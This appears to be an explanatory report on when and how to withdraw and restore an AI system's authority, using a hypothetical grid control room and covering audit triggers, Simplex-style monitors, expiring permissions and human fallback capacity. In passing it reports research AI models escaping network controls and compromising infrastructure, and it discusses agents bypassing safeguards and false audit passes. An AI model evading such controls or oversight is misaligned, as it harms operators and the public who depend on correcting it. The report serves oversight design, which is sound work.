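A weekly count ignores everything that happened in earlier weeks. If the auditors find 4, 5, 4 and 5 errors in four successive weeks, the trigger never fires, although 18 errors in 800 decisions is more than twice the expected number. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward. It uses the formula

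Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k)

where Xₜ is the number of errors in week t and k is an allowance a little above the number expected from a sound AI. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit h. A sound AI produces two errors a week on average, so the control room might set k at 3 and h at 5. The four weeks above would take S to 1, 3, 4 and then 6, and the AI would lose its authority in the fourth week.

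The table compares the weekly count with two versions of this test, starting from S = 0.

| Trigger | Average time to a false rollback at 1% errors | Average time to catch 2% errors | Average time to catch 4% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six errors in one week | 62 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 4 | 88 weeks | 4.2 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 5 | 197 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 1.5 weeks |

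With a limit of 5, the company with 100 sites would have about one false rollback a fortnight instead of three, but it would take a few days longer to catch a faulty AI. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies such a test to groups of interacting AI agents, gives a general rule that the delay grows at most in proportion to the limit.

Medical data show a similar trade-off. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing models that predict patients' risk of disease, ran a cumulative-sum test 48 times with a deliberate change in the data. Doubling the test's limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, while the number of changes detected fell only from 41 to 38. But a limit chosen on one set of data may not hold on another. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates* set one of its monitors to run for 200,000 rounds on average before a false alarm, but on fresh data it lasted about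 154,000.

These tests have a long history in medicine. Researchers have applied them in hindsight to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes using them to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. An alarm would lead to a review rather than automatically switching off the judge, because a judge that blocks unsafe output may be a safeguard. The paper also recommends verifying the fallback before switching the judge off.

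### Rare failures and small groups

A weekly sample of 200 is too small to catch failures that occur once in 10,000 decisions, wherever the trigger is set. The control room makes about 109,000 decisions a year, so about 11 would be failures of this kind, and the auditors would find roughly one. One error in a week is well below the trigger of six. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditors would need to check about 30,000 decisions without finding a failure, which would take almost three years.

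The result might be out of date by then. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) points out that changes to the data, the model or its surroundings can make earlier test results unrepresentative.

Sampling can also miss a small group of cases that the AI handles badly. In an example from deVadoss, an AI fails in 15% of the cases in a group that makes up 1% of its work, and in 2% of all other cases. The limit is 5%. The AI still passes an audit of 400 cases about 85% of the time, because only four or so come from the group. If auditors sampled each group in proportion to its share of the work, they would need about 31,200 cases to have a good chance of clearing an acceptable group of that size. In the control room, the group might be requests that affect hospitals. Sampling those requests separately and more heavily would take far fewer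 cases.

If one rare failure could kill someone, the operator can't wait for a sample to reveal it. Auditors can give the AI staged versions of dangerous requests, and software can check every action against limits the AI may never exceed.

### Weighted scores and mandatory gates

An operator with several measures can add them into one score or give each its own limit. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compares these approaches for AI coding agents, which write and edit software. In his scheme, an agent may act only if

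permission = (the policy selects "act") AND (every mandatory gate returns "pass")

A gate checks one condition, such as whether the agent is writing to a permitted file. It returns pass, fail or unknown, and both fail and unknown block the action. Good results elsewhere cannot make up for a failed gate.

A scoring rule allows exactly that. It gives each warning sign mᵢ a weight wᵢ and permits the action if the total stays below a threshold τ:

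w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ < τ

Zabolotnii took weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6 from an introductory example published by a company that sells such evaluators. With these settings, a clear attempt to write outside the permitted area scores 0.45, which is below the threshold, so it goes ahead.

He tested both rules on 174 constructed cases. Half were harmless, and the other half contained a fault, such as a hidden password or a disabled software test. Of the 63 faults that should have been blocked outright, the score let through 56 and the gates let through none. The score also let through all 24 cases that needed human review. The gates missed seven of those 24 at first, and none after he improved the detectors using the same cases.

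The score did much better when Zabolotnii retuned it in hindsight. With different weights and a threshold of 0.05, it gave the same result as the gates in every case. He proves that this will happen whenever the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, provided that each warning sign is either present or absent and appears alone in at least one case. Any single sign is then enough to block the action, so the score works as a set of gates.

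Gates still have practical advantages, because they have no weights to set badly and a refusal shows which condition failed. But they can only combine the warnings they receive. Another company's AI model, which had not seen the gates, wrote 124 new cases, 79 of which contained faults. The gates and the retuned score each let through 35 of the 79. Some of these misses were test artefacts or lay outside what the detectors were meant to catch. After Zabolotnii removed them, the gates had still missed 16 of 62 faults, about a quarter.

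All of these cases were synthetic, the comparison covered one kind of work, and nobody deployed the system. The study also didn't measure how much harm unnecessary refusals would do in practice. It shows how a badly set score can hide a serious warning, but not how often operators make that mistake.

The gates in the study apply to single actions, whereas an audit covers an AI's actions over a period. In both cases, a good score on one measure should not offset a failure on another. If the control room averaged its six measures, an AI that had switched a line without permission could keep its authority because its complete paperwork raised the average.

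However, separate limits create more false alarms. If each of six independent measures had a 1.6% chance of a false alarm every week, a sound AI would have about a 9% chance of losing its authority each week. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping zero tolerance for things a sound AI should never do, such as acting outside its scope, and using statistical limits for ordinary errors.

Different breaches can also trigger different responses. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes narrowing what the AI may do after one serious breach, switching to more conservative rules if breaches persist, and requiring human authorisation if the risk stays high. It recommends setting the thresholds by weighing missed faults, false alarms, delays and human reviewers' workload.

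### When people can see the threshold coming

People may change their behaviour as a known threshold approaches, which can make a breach more likely. China's stock-market circuit breaker is a well-known example. It came into force on Monday 4 January 2016 and stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, or for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that on the first day, a 5% fall stopped trading at 1:12 pm and the market closed for the day at 1:33. On Thursday, the index had fallen 5% by 9:42 am. When trading resumed 15 minutes later, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes.

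The regulator suspended the system that night. According to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell as the index nears the limit. It also said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump. The Chinese currency had fallen sharply that week, and investors feared that large shareholders were about to sell.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) explain how the effect could work. Some investors sell before a halt because they don't want to be stuck with shares they can't sell during it. Prices have to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. According to an MIT Sloan article, the researchers tested their model on trading in American stock-index futures between 2013 and 2020. Prices became more volatile and trading increased as the market approached the limit,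 broadly as the model predicted.

Other evidence is mixed. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) lists studies of price limits that found a magnet effect and others that found a cooling-off effect. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% limits in detailed data from the Chinese episode, but two trading days are too few to establish whether the effect exists.

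The control room would have a similar problem. If field crews heard that the auditors had found five errors, they might send next week's requests early to avoid a long queue. If that raised requests from 300 to 450 a day, the queue would fill in less than 21 hours after a rollback to ten controllers. Managers might also argue that the next doubtful approval was not an error.

Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) thought the Chinese limits were too low and too close together. Chen advises regulators to set wider limits in markets where prices normally move more. For an AI audit, this means setting the trigger outside the range that a sound system produces by chance. An AI with a 1% error rate would reach three errors in about one week in three, so a trigger at three would be useless. The triggers for partial and full rollback should also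 be far enough apart that the partial rollback has time to work.

Keeping the threshold secret would prevent people from reacting to it, but also from preparing for it. Managers hire extra controllers only if they know what would make them lose the AI. It is better to publish the threshold and conceal which decisions the auditors will check.

### Who audits, and what happens when data are missing

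An auditor can also make a threshold worthless by falsely reporting results just within it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

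The researchers ran a two-year experiment to test whether different incentives would help. According to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the 473 plants joined a new system that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked some of the reports, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants falsely passed, and the plants reduced their pollution.

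This experiment is better evidence than most of what exists on AI auditing because it was a randomised trial with real firms. It applies well to the question of who pays the auditors. An electricity regulator could charge every operator a fee, assign the auditors itself and recheck a few of their results. The experiment is less useful for deciding who is qualified to audit. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure smoke from a chimney, but judging a switching decision takes an experienced controller, and most of them work for operators.

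*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports a similar lack of independence among experts on the most advanced AI, many of whom own shares in the companies that build it. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on auditors selling other services to those companies. Independence matters even when the sample is random and secret, because an operator that decides what counts as an error can still clear itself.

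An operator can avoid a bad result by producing no result, so a missing measurement should count as a breach. Zabolotnii's gates treat "unknown" as a reason to block. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a similar rule for a hospital assistant, which would have to decline or consult a clinician if auditors had checked too few similar cases.

In the control room, auditors could count any sampled decision without a complete record as an error. If they found three bad approvals and four missing records, they would count seven errors and the AI would lose its authority. The operator would gain nothing by losing the record of a bad decision. If no audit took place, the AI's permission would expire at the end of the week.

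The rule can do harm when records disappear for innocent reasons. If a storm damaged the logging system, the rule could remove the AI just when the crews needed it most, perhaps at several sites at once. The operator could keep a second copy of the records elsewhere, and the rule could allow a day to recover them while limiting the AI to routine requests.

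## How is authority withdrawn, and how is it given back?

After an audit breach starts a rollback, the operator has to take away the AI's permissions without dropping the work it was doing, and later decide whether to return them. Engineers have long worked on the withdrawal problem under the name "runtime assurance", a design in which a simple, trusted monitor can switch control from a complex component to a simpler fallback.

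### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but can't be fully verified, with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the aim as gaining the complex controller's features while keeping the simple controller's safety.

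Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but unverified, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system gives the list to the fast program, lets it rearrange the items but not change them, and starts a timer. If the program finishes in time and a quick check confirms the order, the system uses its result. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always in the right order, even if the fast program fails.

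Controlling a machine is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor therefore checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through, even if it looks odd.
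4. If the simple controller could not recover, the monitor blocks the command and gives control to the simple controller.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the machine has settled.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the 747 laws can handle, so that the secondary controller can take over at any time.

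*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states, and the timing of the switch depends on this distinction. An admissible state currently breaks no safety rule. A recoverable state is an admissible one from which the simple controller can keep every later state safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

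The monitor must switch control away from the AI while the state is still recoverable, with a margin because the state can change between checks. A common method is to multiply the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks, and to switch when the state comes within that distance of the recoverable region's boundary. This requires locating the boundary, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule is limited by how well engineers have described the region.

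This design is attractive for AI because engineers can verify the monitor without understanding the complex component. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety check gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it whenever the controller changes. They also warn that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the main controller but cannot replace that confidence.

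### When the fallback is a team of people

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a person was in control and the fallback was automatic. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could wait that long because it could act immediately, whereas a fallback that needed even a minute to get ready would have been too late.

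People who take over from an AI need minutes or hours to find out what has happened before they can safely decide anything. The switch therefore has to come much earlier, and the monitor has to track how long people will take as well as how much work they can do.

Suppose the control room has hired three more controllers. All thirteen can check 312 requests a day, and tests show that they can start within two hours of a breach. Let Q be the number of requests already waiting, a the number that arrive each hour, T the hours before people start work, and m the number they can check each hour. The room can recover if

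Q + aT ≤ 180 and m ≥ a

On an ordinary day, 12.5 requests arrive an hour (a), people take 2 hours to start work (T), and they then clear 13 requests an hour (m). Since 25 requests arrive before they start, people can take over safely if no more than 155 are already waiting, which keeps the queue within 180. If the monitor reads the queue once an hour, another 12 or 13 could arrive between readings, which lowers the limit to about 142. In a storm that brings 900 requests a day, 75 would arrive during the handover, and the queue would then grow by 24 or 25 an hour. Even if it started empty, it would pass 180 a little over six hours after the breach.

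An audit threshold doesn't cover this condition because it measures how well the AI is working, whereas a Simplex monitor checks whether the fallback can still cope. The two can conflict, for example if an audit fails on the morning after a storm. One way to reduce the conflict, drawn from the Boeing 777, is to keep the AI within conditions that people could take over. After a storm warning, control room staff could postpone routine maintenance and call in off-duty controllers while the AI is still working. They could also forbid the AI to arrange the grid in ways controllers cannot follow.

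Even then, the control room would not have the guarantee that Simplex provides. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides that draws on Sha's own, describes Simplex's fallback as highly reliable but lower in performance. People may be both slower and less reliable than an AI. Sha lists human operators and highly complex software among the components that engineers cannot verify. The organization running the control room can't prove that its controllers will cope, so it has to test them.

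### Withdrawing authority step by step

Suppose the auditors report six errors at 10:00 on a Monday, which is enough to trigger a rollback. The control room first freezes new actions. A software gate between the AI and the switching system stops passing on approvals, and new requests collect in a queue. The freeze has to come first because every other step takes time, during which the AI would otherwise approve about 12 requests an hour.

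The operator then removes the AI's credentials, the digital keys that show other systems it has permission to act, because the gate blocks only one route and the AI may have others, such as email or a maintenance database. The withdrawal mechanism must not depend on the AI's cooperation at any point.

Stopping the program that runs the AI may not be enough either. In interim advice in August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on AI agents immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. An opinion article in Gulf News reports that, under this advice, emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for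 Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should not rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because an agent or attacker may bypass them.

OpenAI had this kind of failure in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests, its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These were research models with reduced safeguards, according to Gulf News, so they are weak evidence about how a control room's AI would behave. The incident still shows why an operator needs to know which systems its AI can reach before trying to cut it off.

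The next step is to deal with actions that the AI has already sent. Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction, which may still go through after the agent that sent it has stopped. In the control room, a controller can cancel an approval if the crew has not started work. But if a crew has disconnected a line and is repairing it, reversing the approval could send current through the line and kill someone, so the controller has to leave it disconnected until the crew is clear. If the work is complete, someone still has to check that the equipment matches the records.

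The room can now enter a safe hold. During the hold, the controllers on duty receive a record of which lines are out of service, where crews are working, which requests are urgent and which recent approvals the auditors doubt. Most of this information should come directly from the switches and the crews, because the audit has just raised doubts about the AI's judgement.

The handover is complete when a named controller confirms that they have taken charge and the log records the time. If no one is named, each person on duty may assume someone else is responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's earlier advice that organisations should decide before deployment who can stop an agent.

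*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used developers' public documents and enacted laws to reconstruct how a typical company governs its internal use of AI. The researchers found a named authority who could expand a deployment but none who could reduce it. The documents also described a power to pause, restrict or reroute the AI's work without naming anyone to exercise it. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it.

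In the control room, the thirteen controllers start work at noon with 25 requests waiting. They can check 12 more a day than the crews send, so they clear the backlog in about two days.

### Revoking permissions or letting them expire

An operator can revoke a permission by sending an order that cancels it, or issue short-lived permissions that expire unless the monitor renews them. Both methods withdraw the AI's authority when everything works, but the choice between them matters when something fails.

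*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the simple controller, the machine is no longer safe. Revoking an AI's authority has the same weakness, because a crashed monitor cannot send the order to revoke it.

| What happens | With revocation | With expiring permissions |
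|---|---|---|
| The monitor crashes | The AI keeps its authority | The AI loses its authority when its current permission runs out |
| The connection fails during a breach | The order may never arrive | The AI loses its authority when its current permission runs out |
| The monitor misses a breach | The AI keeps its authority | The AI keeps its authority, because the monitor keeps renewing it |
| The monitor has a long outage while the AI is sound | The AI keeps working | The AI loses its authority unnecessarily |

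The operator can limit unnecessary withdrawals by choosing how long each permission lasts and how often the monitor renews it. If a permission lasted 15 minutes and the monitor renewed it every five, the AI could approve about three more requests after a crash, and an outage of less than ten minutes would not interrupt it. If the permission lasted an hour and the monitor renewed it every 15 minutes, the AI could approve 12 or 13 more requests after a crash, but it could work through outages of up to 45 minutes.

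The operator can use both methods, revoking authority to respond quickly to a known breach and setting it to expire in case the revocation order never arrives. Revocation also works only if the receiving system checks for it, and some systems accept a signed credential until it expires without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* for checking permission at each action instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

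The expiry of the AI's permission has to start the same handover as a failed audit, because expiry alone doesn't assign the work to anyone. If the permission lapses at 3 a.m. and no alarm sounds, requests will pile up just as they would after a shutdown.

Neither method helps when the monitor is working from false records. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, proposes that the monitor first check whether anyone has altered the audit record. If that check fails, the monitor should treat every result in the record as a failure. The document is an Internet-Draft, which is a working proposal and not a standard.

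### Withdrawing authority in stages

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early framework for restricting AI in stages. It is meant for companies that offer powerful models over the internet and so can still control access to them. Such a company can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that companies prepare fallback options for customers before an incident.

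In one hypothetical example, a company raises the limit on how many requests users can send each hour. Some users then build AI agents that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team restores the old limit, but exempts approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services and energy firms. The restored limit stays in place for several months while the company traces the attackers and adds safeguards.

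A control room would probably be on the exempt list. The exemption would protect it from suddenly losing its AI, but would also leave the AI running where mistakes can be very dangerous. The developer is too far away to judge whether thirteen controllers are ready to take over, so the operator needs its own rule.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes automatically reducing an AI's authority in hospital coordination, such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. At Level 0, the AI drafts actions but cannot carry them out. At Level 1, it needs a person's approval, and at Level 2 it can handle defined, low-risk administrative tasks alone. If monitoring shows near misses, delays, unfair results or suspiciously high agreement between the AI and the software that checks it, the system lowers the AI's level and sends the remaining tasks to people.

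ClinGuard responds to problems at two speeds. A failed delivery or a cluster of blocked actions can lower the AI's level, with a design target of seconds, and can stop an action already under way. Slower trends, such as a change in the inputs, can lower the level but cannot stop an action in progress. All of these signs show that the work is going badly, but they may not show that the monitor itself has stopped working. Expiring permissions would help in that case.

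The evidence so far comes from laboratory tests. Wu and colleagues inserted faults into proposed actions, and ClinGuard's checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in tests on synthetic patient records and 87.4% of 500 in tests on a hospital dataset. They designed the faults around what the checks were meant to catch, so real mistakes could be harder to detect. No proposed action passed every check, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests did not show what happens when a working AI loses authority halfway through its tasks.

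The emergency stop took 0.13 milliseconds, but a hospital or the control room would have to wait much longer for a person to take over the work. Because of this delay, partially withdrawing the AI's authority can be useful in the control room after a slight rise in ordinary errors, but not after the AI has failed a mandatory gate.

### Testing the AI before it returns

The operator should first look for the cause of the breach. If the AI was using an outdated map of the grid, updating the map may fix the fault. If nobody finds a cause, a run of good results may only mean that the conditions that exposed the fault have not recurred. A repair also changes the system, so earlier results may no longer apply. ClinGuard sets a new baseline whenever the model, the policies or the procedure changes.

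The AI can then run in shadow mode, where people record and compare its decisions but do not carry them out. The controllers should decide each request before they see the AI's answer, because otherwise they might copy it. When the two disagree, a second controller can decide which was right. If people make mistakes on 3% of requests and the AI on 1%, there will be about 12 disagreements a day, which would use up all 12 of the extra checks the thirteen controllers can do.

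Shadow mode produces evidence much faster than the weekly audit. The auditors checked 200 decisions a week, but the controllers now check all 300 a day as part of their normal work.

A simple formula shows how much a clean run can establish. If the AI's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

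(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean decisions, or one day's work, there is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean decisions, or 100 days, compared with almost three years of weekly audits. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the number of decisions needed to about 47,000, or 158 days.

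The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future work. Requests on the same day may involve the same weather and equipment, so 300 of them may provide less evidence than the formula suggests. Even 100 days of summer requests would provide little evidence about performance in winter storms. The operator can add staged versions of rare situations, but these may differ from real ones.

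A clean run is also too strict a test for ordinary mistakes. An AI with an error rate of exactly 1% meets the control room's standard, but has only about a 5% chance of making 300 correct decisions in a row. The control room should therefore require clean runs only for serious failures that a sound AI should almost never make, and allow a limited number of ordinary errors.

Because nobody acts on the AI's decisions in shadow mode, the controllers cannot see how crews would respond to its approvals or how one approval would affect the next, even if its results are perfect. The AI should therefore regain authority one level at a time. Wu and colleagues plan to test ClinGuard in a similar order at Duke University's hospitals, where each group of units would start in shadow mode and then move to human approval.

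*Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes two checks for AI agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed scripts. Before a script takes over any work, the system must confirm that the slower method it replaces still runs. A person must also authorise each increase in autonomy, and the system monitors reviewers for signs of inattention. If they approve changes within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for three months, the system stops admitting new scripts unattended.

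Their fallback is a slower AI process rather than a team of people, but both checks would suit the control room. Before the AI takes back routine requests, the managers should confirm that the controllers could handle them again if necessary. A record of how carefully managers reviewed the evidence would also make it harder to bring the AI back too soon just because the queue is long.

### Why withdrawal should be quick and restoration slow

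Zagarella proposes that a single failed check should immediately increase the oversight an AI needs. Oversight can relax only after the AI's pass rate has stayed above a threshold for several rounds of checks. The reasoning is that missing a dangerous fault is usually much worse than supervising a sound AI closely for a while.

Slow restoration also prevents control from switching back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a machine to settle under its safe controller for a set time before the complex controller can take over again. Switching is more disruptive when people are involved, because each handover in the control room leaves two hours of unanswered requests.

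With a weekly audit, a faulty AI could easily return too soon. An AI with a 4% error rate has about a 19% chance of staying below the six-error limit in any one week. If one good week were enough to restore it, it would be back after about five weeks on average, even if nobody had fixed anything. If restoration required four good weeks in a row, its chance of passing in any given four weeks would be about one in 800. An AI with a 1% error rate would pass the same four-week test about 94% of the time.

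An AI system should never be able to relax its own thresholds. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that an attacker could otherwise manipulate the system into relaxing them. In their design, the automatic controls can only tighten the limits or stop the AI. They have published the theory and the software but have not yet tested how well the design works in practice.

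A rule that can only tighten limits also has a problem, which Marín and Chaudhary describe. If a system has little data about a group of cases, it may set strict limits for them. The strict limits block more cases, the system counts the blocked cases as further signs of trouble, and the limits stay strict. In the control room, a sound AI could lose more and more of its work this way, so someone has to be able to loosen the limits.

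The 2026 proposals disagree about who should give authority back to the AI. Zagarella would let the system reduce oversight after enough good results, while Weber and Taneja require a person to approve each step. Automatic return prevents a sound AI from sitting idle because nobody wants to take responsibility for restoring its authority. But Zagarella acknowledges that an attacker can speed up the return by inserting false passes into the record. For a control room, it is safer to require both good results and approval from someone who is not responsible for the queue.

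In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internal deployment of its AI and later restored it. Internal deployments are probably among the easier ones to pause, because pausing them doesn't cut off outside customers, so this case is limited evidence about services that the public depends on.

OpenAI also has a rule for acting before the facts are clear. According to Gulf News, when the company's monitoring produces its most severe kind of alert, the activity should pause unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. The control room's AI would approve about six requests in half an hour, but an agent that writes software could do far more. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for such agents.

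### When people do the job worse than the AI

Slow restoration does harm if people make more mistakes than the AI would. Suppose the controllers make nine errors a day, a sound AI makes three and a faulty one makes 12. After an audit finds six errors, there is an 18% chance that the AI is faulty, so it would make about 4.6 errors a day on average. Keeping people in charge for four weeks would then cause about 120 extra errors.

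By this count, the room should not have withdrawn the AI in the first place. But if each of the faulty AI's mistakes does ten times as much harm as a person's, leaving the AI in charge does as much expected harm as about 24 ordinary errors a day, compared with nine with people in charge. The case for waiting therefore depends on how serious the suspected fault is, as well as on how many errors people make. Zagarella similarly warns that too long a waiting period makes recovery from a false alarm disproportionately slow, and he recommends setting the period according to how much harm a mistake could do.

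The operator can also shorten the wait by gathering evidence faster. Four weekly audits cover only 800 decisions, and shadow mode can cover that many in less than three days. Suppose staff review the first 300 shadow decisions and find no more than six errors. A sound AI would do this well about 97% of the time and a faulty one about 4%. The result would reduce the chance that the AI is faulty from 18% to about 1%, and the expected harm from about 24 ordinary errors a day to about four. The operator would then have a good case for returning some routine requests to the AI within days. Requests where a rare failure could kill someone could stay with the controllers for longer.

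The AI can help reduce human errors even while it has no authority. If the controllers settle each disagreement with the AI before they send an approval, its answer can expose a mistake they would have missed. A faulty AI would waste some of their time, but it could not approve anything itself. If people made more harmful mistakes than a faulty AI even with this help, the control room would not have a human-runnable state.

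## What must be in place for people to run the system without the AI?

Counting staff is only the first step in showing that people can run a service without its AI. Thirteen controllers may be enough on paper to run the control room, but it could still fail on the first morning of a rollback if their licences have lapsed, if four of them are on holiday, or if the AI draws the only up-to-date map of the grid.

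### Seven things to test

The table lists conditions an auditor could check to decide whether a system is "human-runnable". The control room needs all of them, because a single missing condition can stop the work.

| Requirement | What a test has to show | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Enough qualified staff | Enough controllers with current qualifications turn up for every shift | The staff list includes people who have moved to other jobs |
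| Current procedures | Controllers can follow the written steps on today's grid | The manual describes equipment that the company has replaced |
| Tools and displays that work without the AI | Controllers can see every line and crew with the AI disconnected | The alarm screen relies on the AI to sort the alarms |
| Readable data | The records are up to date and a person can understand them | The AI keeps its working notes in a format that no other tool opens |
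| Legal authority to act | Each controller may approve a switch, and a named person is in charge | Licences have lapsed, or several managers share the decision |
| A workload people can carry | Controllers keep up with the requests without skipping steps | Requests have increased since the last test |
| A stated time for which they can carry it | The roster covers the longest rollback the operator expects | The last test took one afternoon |

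The room needs more staff if the stated time is long. The figures so far are based on every controller working every day. People can do that for three days, but not for the four weeks that a cautious return of the AI might take. If controllers work five days in seven, the room needs 19 on the payroll to have 13 on duty each day. With only 13 on the payroll, about nine would be on duty. They could check about 223 requests a day, and the queue would reach its limit of 180 in a little over two days.

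A test can also mislead managers if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose ten controllers run the room for one day with the AI's screens switched off and finish with 60 requests waiting. The queue is on course to reach its limit in another two days, but the managers might call the test a success because nothing has gone wrong. The test should therefore compare how fast controllers check requests with how fast crews send them. An auditor should choose the day. Other auditors should check a sample of the decisions, since a tired team can keep up by checking less carefully. The AI can run in shadow mode during the test and take the work back if the queue gets too long.

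### Why the last human-runnable state may no longer exist

The last arrangement that people have shown they can run may be years old. For example, NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK, reports that people did most of the processing of flight plans in the late 1990s, and that software largely took over the job in 2004. By 2023, the old arrangement no longer existed. Staff still had terminals for typing in flight data by hand, but the company had only enough terminals and trained people to correct the few plans that the software rejected.

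The same thing could happen in the control room through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose that three years ago, crews sent 240 requests a day and ten controllers ran the room without the AI. Crews now send 300 requests a day. The supplier has withdrawn the old display and sold the company a new one that depends on the AI. Four of the controllers have retired or let their qualifications lapse. Nobody decided to abolish the fallback, and the emergency plan still describes it.

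A human-runnable state therefore needs an expiry date and a record of when people last showed that they could run the system in that state. The operator can use its own figures to help set the expiry date. In this example, requests grew by nearly 8% a year, while thirteen controllers have only 4% more capacity than they need. If growth continues at that rate, their margin will disappear in a little over six months, so a test they pass on 1 March should expire by 1 September.

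Some changes should make a test result expire sooner. One resignation, for example, would leave twelve controllers, who can check only 288 requests a day. A new display, a change of supplier or a major change to the grid should also require another test, at least of the parts it affects. Controllers can lose skills even if the staff stays the same, which is another reason for a short expiry.

The AI's full authority should expire on the same date. The operator can justify letting the AI act without review partly because people could take the work back. After the expiry date, the operator no longer has good evidence that they could. The rule works like the expiring permissions that protect against a crashed monitor, but over months instead of minutes. It also gives managers a strong reason to hold the test, because the AI loses its full authority if they do nothing.

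On that date, the operator should follow the same rule as after a failed fallback test, giving the controllers as many requests as they can handle while the AI keeps the rest for a limited time. This would also get the controllers back into practice and help them pass the next test.

This rule has less effect the longer an operator has neglected its fallback. If only six controllers remain qualified, the AI would keep 156 requests a day, more than half the total. An outside regulator would then need to set a deadline for rebuilding the team and penalize the operator for missing it.

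### How long the control room can last

The time before the control room reaches its limit depends on the gap between the work that arrives and the work that people can do. If B is the number of requests that can still safely join the queue, a is the number that arrive each day and m is the manual capacity, then

time until the limit = B/(a − m), as long as a is greater than m

B is 180 when the queue is empty. The table shows how the time changes with the number of controllers, assuming they all work every day and spread their shifts around the clock.

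| Qualified controllers | Requests they can check each day | Daily growth of the queue | Time until 180 are waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
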